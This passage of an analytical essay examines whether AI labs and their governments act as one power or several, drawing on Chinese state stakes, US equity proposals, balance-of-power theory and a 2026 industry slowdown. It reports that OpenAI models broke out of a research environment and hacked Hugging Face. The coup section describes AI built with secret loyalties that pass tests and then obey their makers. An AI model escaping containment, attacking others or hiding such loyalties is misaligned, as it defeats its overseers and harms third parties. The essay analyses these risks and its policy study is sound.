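Golden shares are no longer distinctive to China. Caixin's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) reports that more governments now use them in cross-border mergers, which lets governments supervise a company continuously instead of approving a deal once. The U.S. government took a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company.

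State money in the newer AI labs looks less like control. WireScreen studied five independent developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. Moonshot's Chinese operating company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced those shareholders' own investors and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1 percent of the company. The national pension fund had 7.4 percent, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7 percent and the city of Yangzhou about 1 percent. Yang Zhilin, the founder, had 51.8 percent. A city that invested in Moonshot through a fund probably has no say in what the company trains.

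The state holds a tiny stake in DeepSeek, but the stake carries voting rights. In June 2026 the company took outside money for the first time, about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Investors had to invest through a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that they got no votes and can't sell for five years. The exception was the state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights. WireScreen puts the fund's share at 0.28 percent, against 81.6 percent for Liang. That is too small to decide a vote, and the reported terms don't mention a veto. The stake may be valuable to the government because it gives the state a formal place in the company that no private investor has.

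**Military-civil fusion** is the policy of moving civilian technology into the armed forces. Segal says that China has spent a decade building a comprehensive plan for it. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite reports that the Chinese military is exploring DeepSeek's models for field intelligence and combat systems, and that mass surveillance systems already use them. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing is an American judgement and doesn't show that either firm takes orders from the Chinese military.

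State control extends to researchers' travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad. The controls began at DeepSeek earlier in the year, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, and employers were asking researchers to hand over their passports. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the restrictions seem to be informal. Researchers can quit a lab, which is a problem for the American government too, and the restrictions address it by keeping them in the country, though they can't make them work hard.

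The Chinese state can block the sale of an AI company to a foreign buyer even after the company has moved its office abroad. Manus, a start-up known for an AI agent, moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, which would close its Chinese operations. Beijing opened a review, arguing that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and barred its two founders from leaving China (Fortune, 2026). On 27 April 2026, the state planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line announcement (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

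Most of these measures block something, such as a trip or a sale, but Beijing also influences what AI models say. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to reflect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's models censor discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the status of Taiwan. Washington has not imposed anything comparable on an American lab.

### Chinese labs with plans of their own

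Segal writes that there is "little question" that the Party is in command, setting long-term strategy and directing private energy towards it. He also says that the interests of the firms and the state don't always overlap.

The companies compete. Caixin (2025) describes the large platforms fighting for dominance while several start-ups gave up building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI products run on. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. A government planning the industry centrally would probably not arrange it this way. But some platforms also invest in their rivals. Tencent, which makes its own frontier models, has invested in all five of the start-ups that WireScreen studied, and Alibaba has invested in three.

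DeepSeek's fundraising shows its founder, Liang Wenfeng, protecting his own aims. People had expected a state chip fund to lead the June round, but according to Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, Liang led it himself with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. He had told investors that DeepSeek wanted only to make AI more intelligent.

In July DeepSeek suspended a second funding round, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition between the United States and China went viral. Fan and Li (2026) report this sequence, but no one has shown that officials asked for the pause. Sacra, a research firm, cites a report that DeepSeek raised $15.9 billion in October, so if officials were displeased, their displeasure didn't last.

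This evidence shows that Chinese labs have strategies of their own, but not that any of them has final authority. Liang kept control of DeepSeek, but nothing suggests that Beijing tried to take it from him. Manus's founders wanted something that the government opposed, and they lost. Competition among firms is also compatible with Party command, because the Party can let them compete for customers and step in when one tries to leave.

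### Washington considers becoming a shareholder

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the US government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) notes that this is close to the position of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. The stakes would be voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate its shares, that Altman first suggested the idea to the administration in early 2025, and that Anthropic was not in talks.

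Officials disagreed about where the shares should go. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted them to seed Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Under the plan that emerged around the start of July, OpenAI would give up a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, and every other leading American lab would give up the same share. Tom's Hardware reports that the plan might need an act of Congress.

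A 5 percent stake without special rights would barely affect who controls OpenAI. The government's existing investments suggest that such a stake might even reduce the government's leverage. Fortune (2026) put federal stakes in companies at $27 billion in July, including one in the chipmaker Intel. The terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel had let the government claim money back and share in profits, but it dropped those terms when it took shares.

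Bernie Sanders wants something much bigger. The summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, published on 18 June, proposes a one-time tax of 50 percent of the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, paid in shares to a public fund. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders's Senate office estimated that it would start at $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

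With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not force one through against united private shareholders. It could therefore stop a lab from releasing a model more easily than it could make the lab build one. It would also hold half of every large AI company, so its seven members would know all the rivals' plans and could block any of them. The labs would then no longer be clearly separate entries on a list of companies.

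However, the commission would not make the United States a more unitary actor. Its members must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but are not required to promote national security. The commission could hinder a president who wanted the labs to work together on a weapon, and it might be one more body that could obstruct a deal between Washington and a foreign government.

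### The case for nationalisation and the case against

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that the companies trained their models on humanity's accumulated knowledge, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own much of the result. He adds that voting shares would let the public block harmful decisions. The socialist magazine Jacobin calls for going further in *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), arguing that executives who predict devastation for workers can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued on 30 October that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that a few very rich men should not control it.

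Opponents think nationalisation would do more harm than the problems it is meant to solve. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, separates "hard" nationalisation, where the state owns the companies, from the "soft" kind, which includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. He objects to both because officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to pursue, and he thinks rival firms discover this better by trying things. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that Sanders's threshold would reach well beyond the leading companies.

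Some critics worry more about the incentives that shareholdings give a state than about too much state power. Quartz reports Senator Elizabeth Warren's concern that a government with money in OpenAI or Anthropic has a strong reason to rescue it. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* raises the difficulty of regulating a company that one partly owns. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models while the two sides discussed the stake. A government that owned 5 percent would gain from approving a release, so the shares might give OpenAI more influence over Washington than Washington gained over the company.

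This objection is strong against a small passive stake but weaker against full nationalisation, which would remove the private shareholders who gain from a bailout. Even then, the government would be judging the safety of its own products. Ackerman's argument also only works with more than half the stock, since half the votes can't force a company to change direction. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether officials or executives would handle dangerous AI better, and the answer may change with each president. A further question is whether one merged project would be safer than several competing labs.

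By early December 2026, none of the proposals had become policy and OpenAI had not announced any transfer of shares. Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and in June it had no official cosponsors. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January. For now, export rules and reviews of new models give the government more control over the labs than the 5 percent plan would.

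### Singh and Reuel's four modes

Maanya Singh and Anka Reuel object to treating relations between states and AI companies as zero-sum. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI firm to influence, constrain or enable the other. Either side can strengthen or weaken the other, which gives four modes of power, and each mode works through political, economic or technical means. For example, a government can weaken a firm politically by mandating audits, economically by imposing fines, or technically by cutting off electricity or chips.

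They cite Trump's support for Stargate, a plan for OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, as a case of a state strengthening firms, and DeepSeek as a case of a firm strengthening a state. Given events since then, OpenAI and DeepSeek also fit the other modes.

| Mode | OpenAI and Washington | DeepSeek and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| State strengthens firm | Backing for Stargate and lighter regulation in 2025 | Investment by the national AI fund, June 2026 |
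| State weakens firm | Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Approval needed for staff travel, 2026 |
| Firm strengthens state | Models for the Pentagon | Censored answers and surveillance tools |
| Firm weakens state | Keeping GPT-4's technical details secret, which hampers oversight | No clear case, though anyone abroad can retrain its open models to remove the censorship |

The table shows that Beijing both funds and restricts DeepSeek, and that Washington promotes the company whose launch it delayed. Adding up the rows won't show who is winning, because Singh and Reuel say they have no numerical measure of either side's power. They acknowledge that they cover only the major powers, mostly between 2023 and 2025, and that they can't always tell whether a company means to weaken a state. They also leave out later reactions, such as a government coming to depend on the surveillance tools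 that at first made it stronger.

Two allied countries also strengthen and constrain each other, so we can't tell whether a lab and its government are one actor or two just by finding all four modes between them. To count them, we still need to know who wins when they disagree.

### Is "one Chinese pole" better founded?

China looks more like a single actor than the United States does, though the two governments differ little in how they control companies' foreign dealings. Beijing stopped the sale of Manus, and Washington stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models. Beijing's action was harder to resist because it undid a deal two companies had already announced and kept the founders in the country. American firms can also sue their government, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation, and sometimes win. Chinese courts answer to the Party, so a lab there has no comparable defence.

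Neither government has made rival labs pool their models or chips. Beijing could probably do so more easily, since it already restricts what private firms' models may say and where their researchers may travel. It would also have more reason to, because it has far less computing power to share out. Still, the state's 18.1 percent stake in Moonshot is split among eighteen different bodies, and a pension fund and a city government may want different things from an AI company.

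Outsiders treat both China and the United States as single actors. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies, and Chinese officers once saw AlphaGo as a measure of American strength.

So the case for treating China as one pole is stronger than the case for treating the United States as one, mainly because nobody outside the Party can overturn what the Party decides. It is hard to say how much stronger, because there is far less public evidence from China. Anthropic's dispute with Washington produced a long public court record, while Beijing explained its decision on Manus in one line. If a Chinese lab had quietly ignored a ministry for a year, we would probably never have heard about it.

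## Whether rival labs balance against one another

Labs under the same government could still restrain one another. If they combined against whichever of them was about to dominate, as states do, that would be a reason to count them as separate powers even though Washington can overrule them all. So far, most of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do to each other looks like ordinary business rivalry, but some of it is harder to classify.

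### Competition and balancing

A company competes when it tries to win customers, staff or investors from other companies. An actor balances when it tries to stop another from becoming dominant, sometimes at its own expense. During the Napoleonic Wars, for example, Britain paid Austria, Prussia and Russia to keep armies in the field because it didn't want France to rule the continent.

It can be hard to tell balancing from commercial competition, because balancing includes building up one's own strength. A lab that buys more chips after a rival pulls ahead could be doing either. Changes of partner are better evidence. A state that balances changes sides when a different state becomes the strongest, whereas a company has little reason to drop a profitable partner just because the partner is doing well.

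Google's relationship with Anthropic is a good test. Google's first investment in Anthropic became public in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT had put OpenAI well ahead. By early 2025 Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, without votes or a board seat, and that October Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. At the time this could have looked like balancing, with Google paying a weaker lab to hold back the leader, much as Britain had paid Prussia.

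But the leader changed. In September 2026 the technology critic Dave Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). If Google had been balancing, it would by then have had a reason to withdraw its support, but nothing public suggests that it withdrew. It also had strong commercial reasons to stay. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, so each 1 percent that Google still held was worth nearly $10 billion.

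In 2025 OpenAI agreed to rent computing power from Google, which also owns a share of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Great powers have sometimes traded heavily with their enemies, but they have not usually owned part of an enemy or housed its weapons.

### Kaplan's six rules

Kaplan's model of a balance-of-power system has six rules that the essential actors must generally follow for the system to last. The table lists each rule in plain words, next to the closest thing the labs do.

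| Kaplan's rule | Closest conduct among the labs |
|---|---|
| 1. Increase your capabilities, but negotiate rather than fight | They spend heavily on computing power and settle most disputes by contract |
| 2. Fight rather than miss a chance to increase your capabilities | They hire away one another's researchers and sometimes sue |
| 3. Stop fighting rather than destroy an essential actor | Larger companies have absorbed weaker labs |
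| 4. Oppose any actor or coalition that tends towards predominance | No lasting coalition against the leading lab |
| 5. Constrain actors who want an authority above the members | Several lab leaders have asked for common federal rules |
| 6. Let a defeated actor back in as an acceptable partner, or promote a minor actor | A lab can come back if it finds the money, whether or not its rivals accept it |

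The fourth rule is what most people mean by a balance of power. The third and sixth rules support it by keeping enough possible partners in the system. Europe after Napoleon's first defeat shows how the three work together. The victors left France as a great power, and in January 1815, less than a year after their armies had entered Paris, Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France against Prussia and Russia. They could not have done this if the victors had broken France up.

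The labs depart furthest from Kaplan's fifth rule, under which actors resist anyone who wants to put an authority over them, because that would end their independence. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed laws that would bind Anthropic. Companies can want such laws because they are already subject to a government, and a new law might burden them less than their competitors, or might protect them all from a danger that none can handle alone.

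### Beaten rivals

Technology companies have shown little interest in preserving weak rivals. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. Inflection had been building models not far behind the best, but after the deal it turned to software for businesses. It may have been too small to count as essential in Kaplan's sense, but the deal removed a possible fifth or sixth competitor, and rival companies did nothing to stop it.

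OpenAI was vulnerable in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman. The board reportedly approached Amodei about merging the company with Anthropic, and he declined. He may have done so because merging with a company whose staff were threatening to leave would have been a bad bargain, rather than because he wanted to preserve OpenAI as a competitor. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. In February 2025 a group led by Musk, another rival, offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and its board refused.

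The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was the closest thing to a defeat in 2026. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, as a competitor would. But Altman also said that the agreement reflected limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and opposed Anthropic's supply chain designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

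OpenAI thus took the contract but did not try to destroy Anthropic. Its restraint was probably self-interested, since a government that could label one American lab a supply chain risk could label another. If the labs had been combining against anyone, it would have been Washington, and a serious attempt would have meant refusing the work that Anthropic had lost, which none of the large labs did.

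Anthropic partly returned to favour on 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld the designation, when Amodei joined the heads of other AI companies at the White House and signed a safety accord. The president had readmitted him, although the Pentagon still had not. Under Kaplan's sixth rule, the other members of the system decide whether to accept a defeated actor, but here the government above them decided.

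### Political money and rival rules

The labs also oppose one another through politics. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a new political group, Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to spend opposing strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour more regulation. In 2025 Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

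Kahn reports that David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, thinks Anthropic is trying to dominate by using fear to get rules that only it can easily comply with. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, for example by exempting companies whose revenue or training costs fall below a threshold. If Amodei is right about the effect of these rules, they would work a little like Kaplan's fourth rule, because they burden the actors nearest the top. But a burden on every leading lab does not stop one of them from beating the others.

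Rival labs lobby the same government for rules they prefer, as car makers and banks do. This differs from balancing between states, which have no common legislature to lobby.

### Slowing down together

In the summer of 2026, the labs came closer to acting as a group. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

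Rival labs can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each lab gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would get more if both slowed. A lab that breaks an agreement to slow gains 1. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *d* and the penalty is *P*, the agreement holds only when *d* × *P* is at least 1. With even odds of detection, the penalty has to be at least 2. The labs therefore need both inspection and punishment. Fortune (2026) says they wanted roughly this from the government, a neutral way to check that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules.

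OpenAI has shown that a lab can hold back a little on its own. It paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold. But OpenAI was fixing its own security, and a short pause doesn't show that it would have accepted falling far behind.

Amodei proposed a plan on 12 September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. His plan has three steps:

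1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

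The plan's first step would help with detection, but most of the punishment would require a government. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Hassabis had publicly endorsed the essay's direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

This was cooperation among rivals on an unusual scale, but the leader proposed it, so it wasn't balancing against the leader. If every lab slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would stay ahead. In Kaplan's system, the trailing labs should have made the proposal and Anthropic should have resisted it. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and especially doubts that the head of the winning company should have this role. An arms control agreement would be a fairer comparison than a balancing coalition, because it also tends to preserve existing positions while reducing a danger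 that both sides face.

Amodei also wrote that foreign competition limited the slowdown, since democracies could slow only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones. The labs were therefore willing to restrain themselves against each other only as long as the United States stayed ahead, as parts of a single power would be.

### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. The plaintiffs argue that a coordinated slowdown gives paying customers a worse product than competition would. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

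Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem. In his essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work. Senator Josh Hawley had said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

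The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Their main evidence is the July petition and a set of public statements made on one day, and American courts usually require more than companies behaving alike. Still, the lawsuit matters for how well Kaplan's model can fit the labs. States that fear a rival can ally against it without anyone's permission, but American labs that agreed to hold back a rival would risk prosecution, and no American court would enforce their pact if it illegally restrained trade. Antitrust law also lets the government sue a company that abuses a monopoly, so the government claims the job of opposing predominance for itself.

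The labs can sign enforceable contracts for chips and office space, but the pace of their research is closer to anarchy. No law yet punishes a lab for racing, and a private agreement to stop racing might be illegal. The labs therefore face some of the same insecurity as Kaplan's states but lack the states' main remedy for it.

The president then convened the labs himself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page accord sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluation and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", so a lab that breaks it faces no stated penalty. On the same day, OpenAI launched several products meant to make AI more independent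 in everyday life. In the example above, the accord may raise *d* but leaves *P* close to zero.

By November, Amodei was proposing legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself without enough human control (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the proposed rules voluntarily.

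### One Western project or several

Even if labs don't balance against one another as states do, having several of them might still be a safeguard. A government or company with the only powerful AI could do things that nobody else could check. When there are several labs, researchers at one can recognise another's false claims or hidden dangers, and customers and officials can switch to a different lab. Sacks has made a version of this argument against Anthropic, saying that AI is too powerful to centralise.

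Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the opposite idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Hadshar and Davidson compare having several Western AGI projects with having one, looking at racing, the concentration of power, and model security.

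A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. Hadshar and Davidson think this gain is smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might race each other and regulation could also slow development if there were several projects. Competition can also push companies towards safety. For example, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

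It is harder to judge how pooling all Western chips would affect the race with China. Pooling might speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to pause when the work became dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, a large official project might be slow and bureaucratic, and politicians who had created it to beat China might find it hard to stop.

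A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more attractive target, so it might face more serious attacks, and face them sooner. A very large project could even have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined.

Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Customers would probably have less access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals. It would also be closer to the government, partly because the president would not have to split his limited time among several projects. They consider ways to design a safer project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but the people such a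 rule was meant to restrain could reverse it. They conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance, but stress that they are very uncertain.

The best objection to relying on rival labs to balance one another is that every extra project is another chance for someone to build something disastrous. If each of five projects independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 23 percent. Real labs use similar methods and learn from one another, so their failures are probably correlated, which would lower the figure. The objection still matters because rivals' caution doesn't help much if one careless lab is enough to cause a disaster. Some people also see slowness as the main advantage of an official project.

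Events since 2024 have weakened one of Hadshar and Davidson's premises, that it is "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western labs. By the end of 2026 Washington had shown that it could block a release, but it had no law on how fast labs may develop models, and its September accord relied on the labs to police themselves. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about closeness to government looks better founded, since the White House already influences who gets the strongest models first. A single project would make that influence much easier to use.

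### Coups with AI

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine the concern about power in a longer paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. They start from the fact that a coup needs many soldiers to follow illegal orders and many officials to keep the government running, and that both can refuse. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent.

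AI could enable a coup in at least three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military systems passed every test and then obeyed those leaders during a coup. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that was far better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power gradually until a coup was possible.

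Having several labs helps most against secret loyalties and exclusive access. Experts at an independent lab might find a secret loyalty in a rival's system, and a government that buys critical systems from several suppliers doesn't depend on one company for its whole army. Exclusive access is also hard to keep when a competitor is about to release something similar. Davidson and his colleagues recommend buying from several independent suppliers, auditing systems for secret loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems more widely.

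The first way is different because the danger comes from the customer. A president who wanted obedient soldiers would need just one willing lab, which would be easier to find among five. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a mild example, since one lab refused a condition and the government turned to others. A single lab with firm principles might be a better check here, but only if the government couldn't take it over.

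Sharing the strongest systems widely also increases the chance that someone misuses a model that is good at hacking or weapons design. Armies today still consist mostly of people, so the argument depends on how far governments go in replacing soldiers with AI. Davidson and his colleagues describe what very advanced AI could allow, and propose preparing for it before it exists.

### Checks inside a power

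Those who want several labs because they fear a coup want checks within a country, which are different from a balance of power between countries. James Madison described such checks in 1788, when he defended the separation of powers in the proposed American constitution: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Congress, the president and the courts can each obstruct the others, which protects Americans from their own government. But foreign states still deal with one United States, and no one counts each branch as a separate power.

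Rival labs are a weaker check on one another than the branches of the US government are. Congress can refuse funding and a court can strike down an order, but no lab can veto what another does. A lab can publish research that exposes a rival's mistake, hire people who leave in protest, or offer the public an alternative. These are closer to the ways newspapers and universities restrain a government.

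The two kinds of restraint can work against each other. Merging all the American labs might strengthen the United States against China, which would improve the balance between the two countries if China were ahead. But it would also remove one of the checks on whoever controlled the merged lab. Someone who sees a Chinese victory as the main danger and someone more worried about an American dictatorship could agree on every fact in Hadshar and Davidson's analysis and still disagree about whether to merge the labs.

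### A lab that pulls away

The hardest case is a lab that gets far ahead by using AI to do its research, which people already worry about. The investor Gavin Baker claimed in August that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei says AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but that this is very different from leaving only one or a few companies.

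A modest lead could become a large one if labs automate their research. Suppose lab A does so three months before labs B and C, which are level with each other, and automation makes research four times as fast. By the time B and C automate theirs, A has made twelve months of progress at the old speed. A is still three months ahead on the calendar, but its lead in research progress is four times as large.

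Now suppose that B and C merge as soon as A pulls ahead, and that their combined computing power makes their research 1.4 times as fast. They reach automation after about two months instead of three, when A is ahead by about eight and a half months of progress at the old speed. They then move faster than A and catch up in roughly another five months. So a coalition could work in principle, but only if A did nothing decisive for about seven months. If A's research kept getting faster as its models improved, B and C might never catch up.

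Real rivals would also have trouble acting quickly. They might not know that lab A had pulled ahead, since a lab can use a model internally without releasing it. Embedded evaluators could shorten this delay if they were free to warn someone. A merger would take time to arrange and have to pass antitrust review. If Anthropic were the runaway lab, Google could cut off its chips, which is probably the strongest action any lab could take against another. But Google would have to break a contract and damage its own investment, and Anthropic would still have the chips it rents from Amazon.

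Washington could act faster. It made Anthropic withdraw two models within a day, but the order didn't affect research inside the company, which is where the lead would grow. To stop a runaway lab, officials would have to interrupt its computing power or take control of its data centres, and the courts haven't decided how far the government may go. Pressing the cloud companies, which have large government contracts, might work better than pressing the lab itself.

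But the government may not want to stop it. A lab that put the United States far ahead of China would be useful to any president, and one whose leaders were his allies would be useful to him personally. In that case the government and the lab would form a single actor, and the remaining checks would be Congress, the courts, the other labs and the lab's own employees. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear this situation most from exclusive access. If the president and the lab's leaders distrusted each other, as Trump and Amodei did for much of 2026, the government would be a much more reliable check.

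Foreign states would have the strongest motive to act. China could not count on American courts to protect it, and the Chinese military researchers in Xiao's study already treated private labs' abilities as American ones. China could speed up its own projects or steal the lab's model weights. It could also try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come from, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest for a centralised American project. China would then be applying Kaplan's fourth rule, but to the United States.

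Even a friendly government may respond more to a lab's home country than to the lab itself. After Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, the British government began assessing how much losing access to the leading American models would harm Britain, Kahn reports, citing the *Financial Times*. It was worried partly about Washington's decision, which Anthropic had opposed. China would probably react much more strongly to a runaway lab, and its reaction might make Washington less willing to restrain the lab, since slowing it down would then mean giving up part of the American lead.

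## Blocs and alliances as single AI powers

Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, yet it lost access to Anthropic's new models in June 2026 on the same day as everyone else. Many people who count AI powers would still put the two countries in one Western bloc. Whether that bloc counts as a single AI power depends on what its members have agreed to do together and whether one of them can refuse.

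### When several states make one unit

States in a bloc coordinate, but they count as a single AI power only if they also pool the capability that matters, so that the group can use all of it, and share a decision procedure that binds members who disagree.

The United States failed this test at first. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress could ask the thirteen states for money but couldn't tax anyone. In 1786 it asked for $3.8 million and reportedly received $663. The Constitution that took effect in 1789 let Congress tax people directly and made federal law override state law. The states had roughly the same people, land and ships under both, but only the Constitution let them act as one power.

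NATO is closer to the first arrangement. Its members plan together and some of their forces serve under common commanders, but they decide by consensus. Its treaty commits each member to answer an attack on any of them with "such action as it deems necessary", which could be very little.

Kaplan called groups like NATO "bloc actors", and Boulding described them as neither quite national nor quite universal. They matter in two of Kaplan's six models of the international system. In the loose bipolar system, two states have grown much larger than the rest, and the others either join loose blocs around them or stay neutral. In the tight version, the neutrals disappear and virtually only the two blocs remain. None of the six models has three or more blocs, so none fits a count that gives one entry each to America with its allies, China, and Europe.

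Kaplan also noted that alliances are informal, and that particular alliances often form and dissolve in a balance-of-power system. A list of AI blocs could therefore go out of date much faster than a list of states.

Waltz did not count alliances as poles, much as an economist counts the firms in a market and not the deals between them. In his view the Cold War was bipolar because two states were far stronger than any others, not because there were two blocs. China broke with the Soviet Union around 1960 and France left NATO's military command in 1966, but there were still two poles. In 1956 the United States could force Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt because it didn't need their strength to match the Soviet Union.

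This last point is weaker for AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. If Taiwan stopped exporting, the United States would lose far more AI capability than it lost military capability when France left NATO's command. Waltz's rule still seems right for counting powers, because Taiwan has no say in what Washington does with American labs. But the next generation of American computing power depends on other governments.

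### The European Union

In 1979 Waltz thought that western Europe had the people and wealth to become a third great power, but only if its states acted as one in foreign and military policy. In 2000, with the Soviet Union gone, his *Structural Realism after the Cold War* listed the European Union, "or Germany leading a coalition", among the candidates that might balance the United States, along with China, Japan and, in the more distant future, Russia.

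Waltz thought the European Union already had the population, resources, technology and military capabilities of a great power, but lacked the organisation and collective will to use them. It could act on foreign and military policy only with its members' consent, and he argued that a group that needs consensus can carry out only "fairly inconsequential" policies. His example was Yugoslavia, where the Union did not stop a war among its near neighbours. He added that western Europe had failed to make its own foreign policy when it had six or nine members who feared the Soviet Union, so a bigger Union with less to fear had even less hope of doing so.

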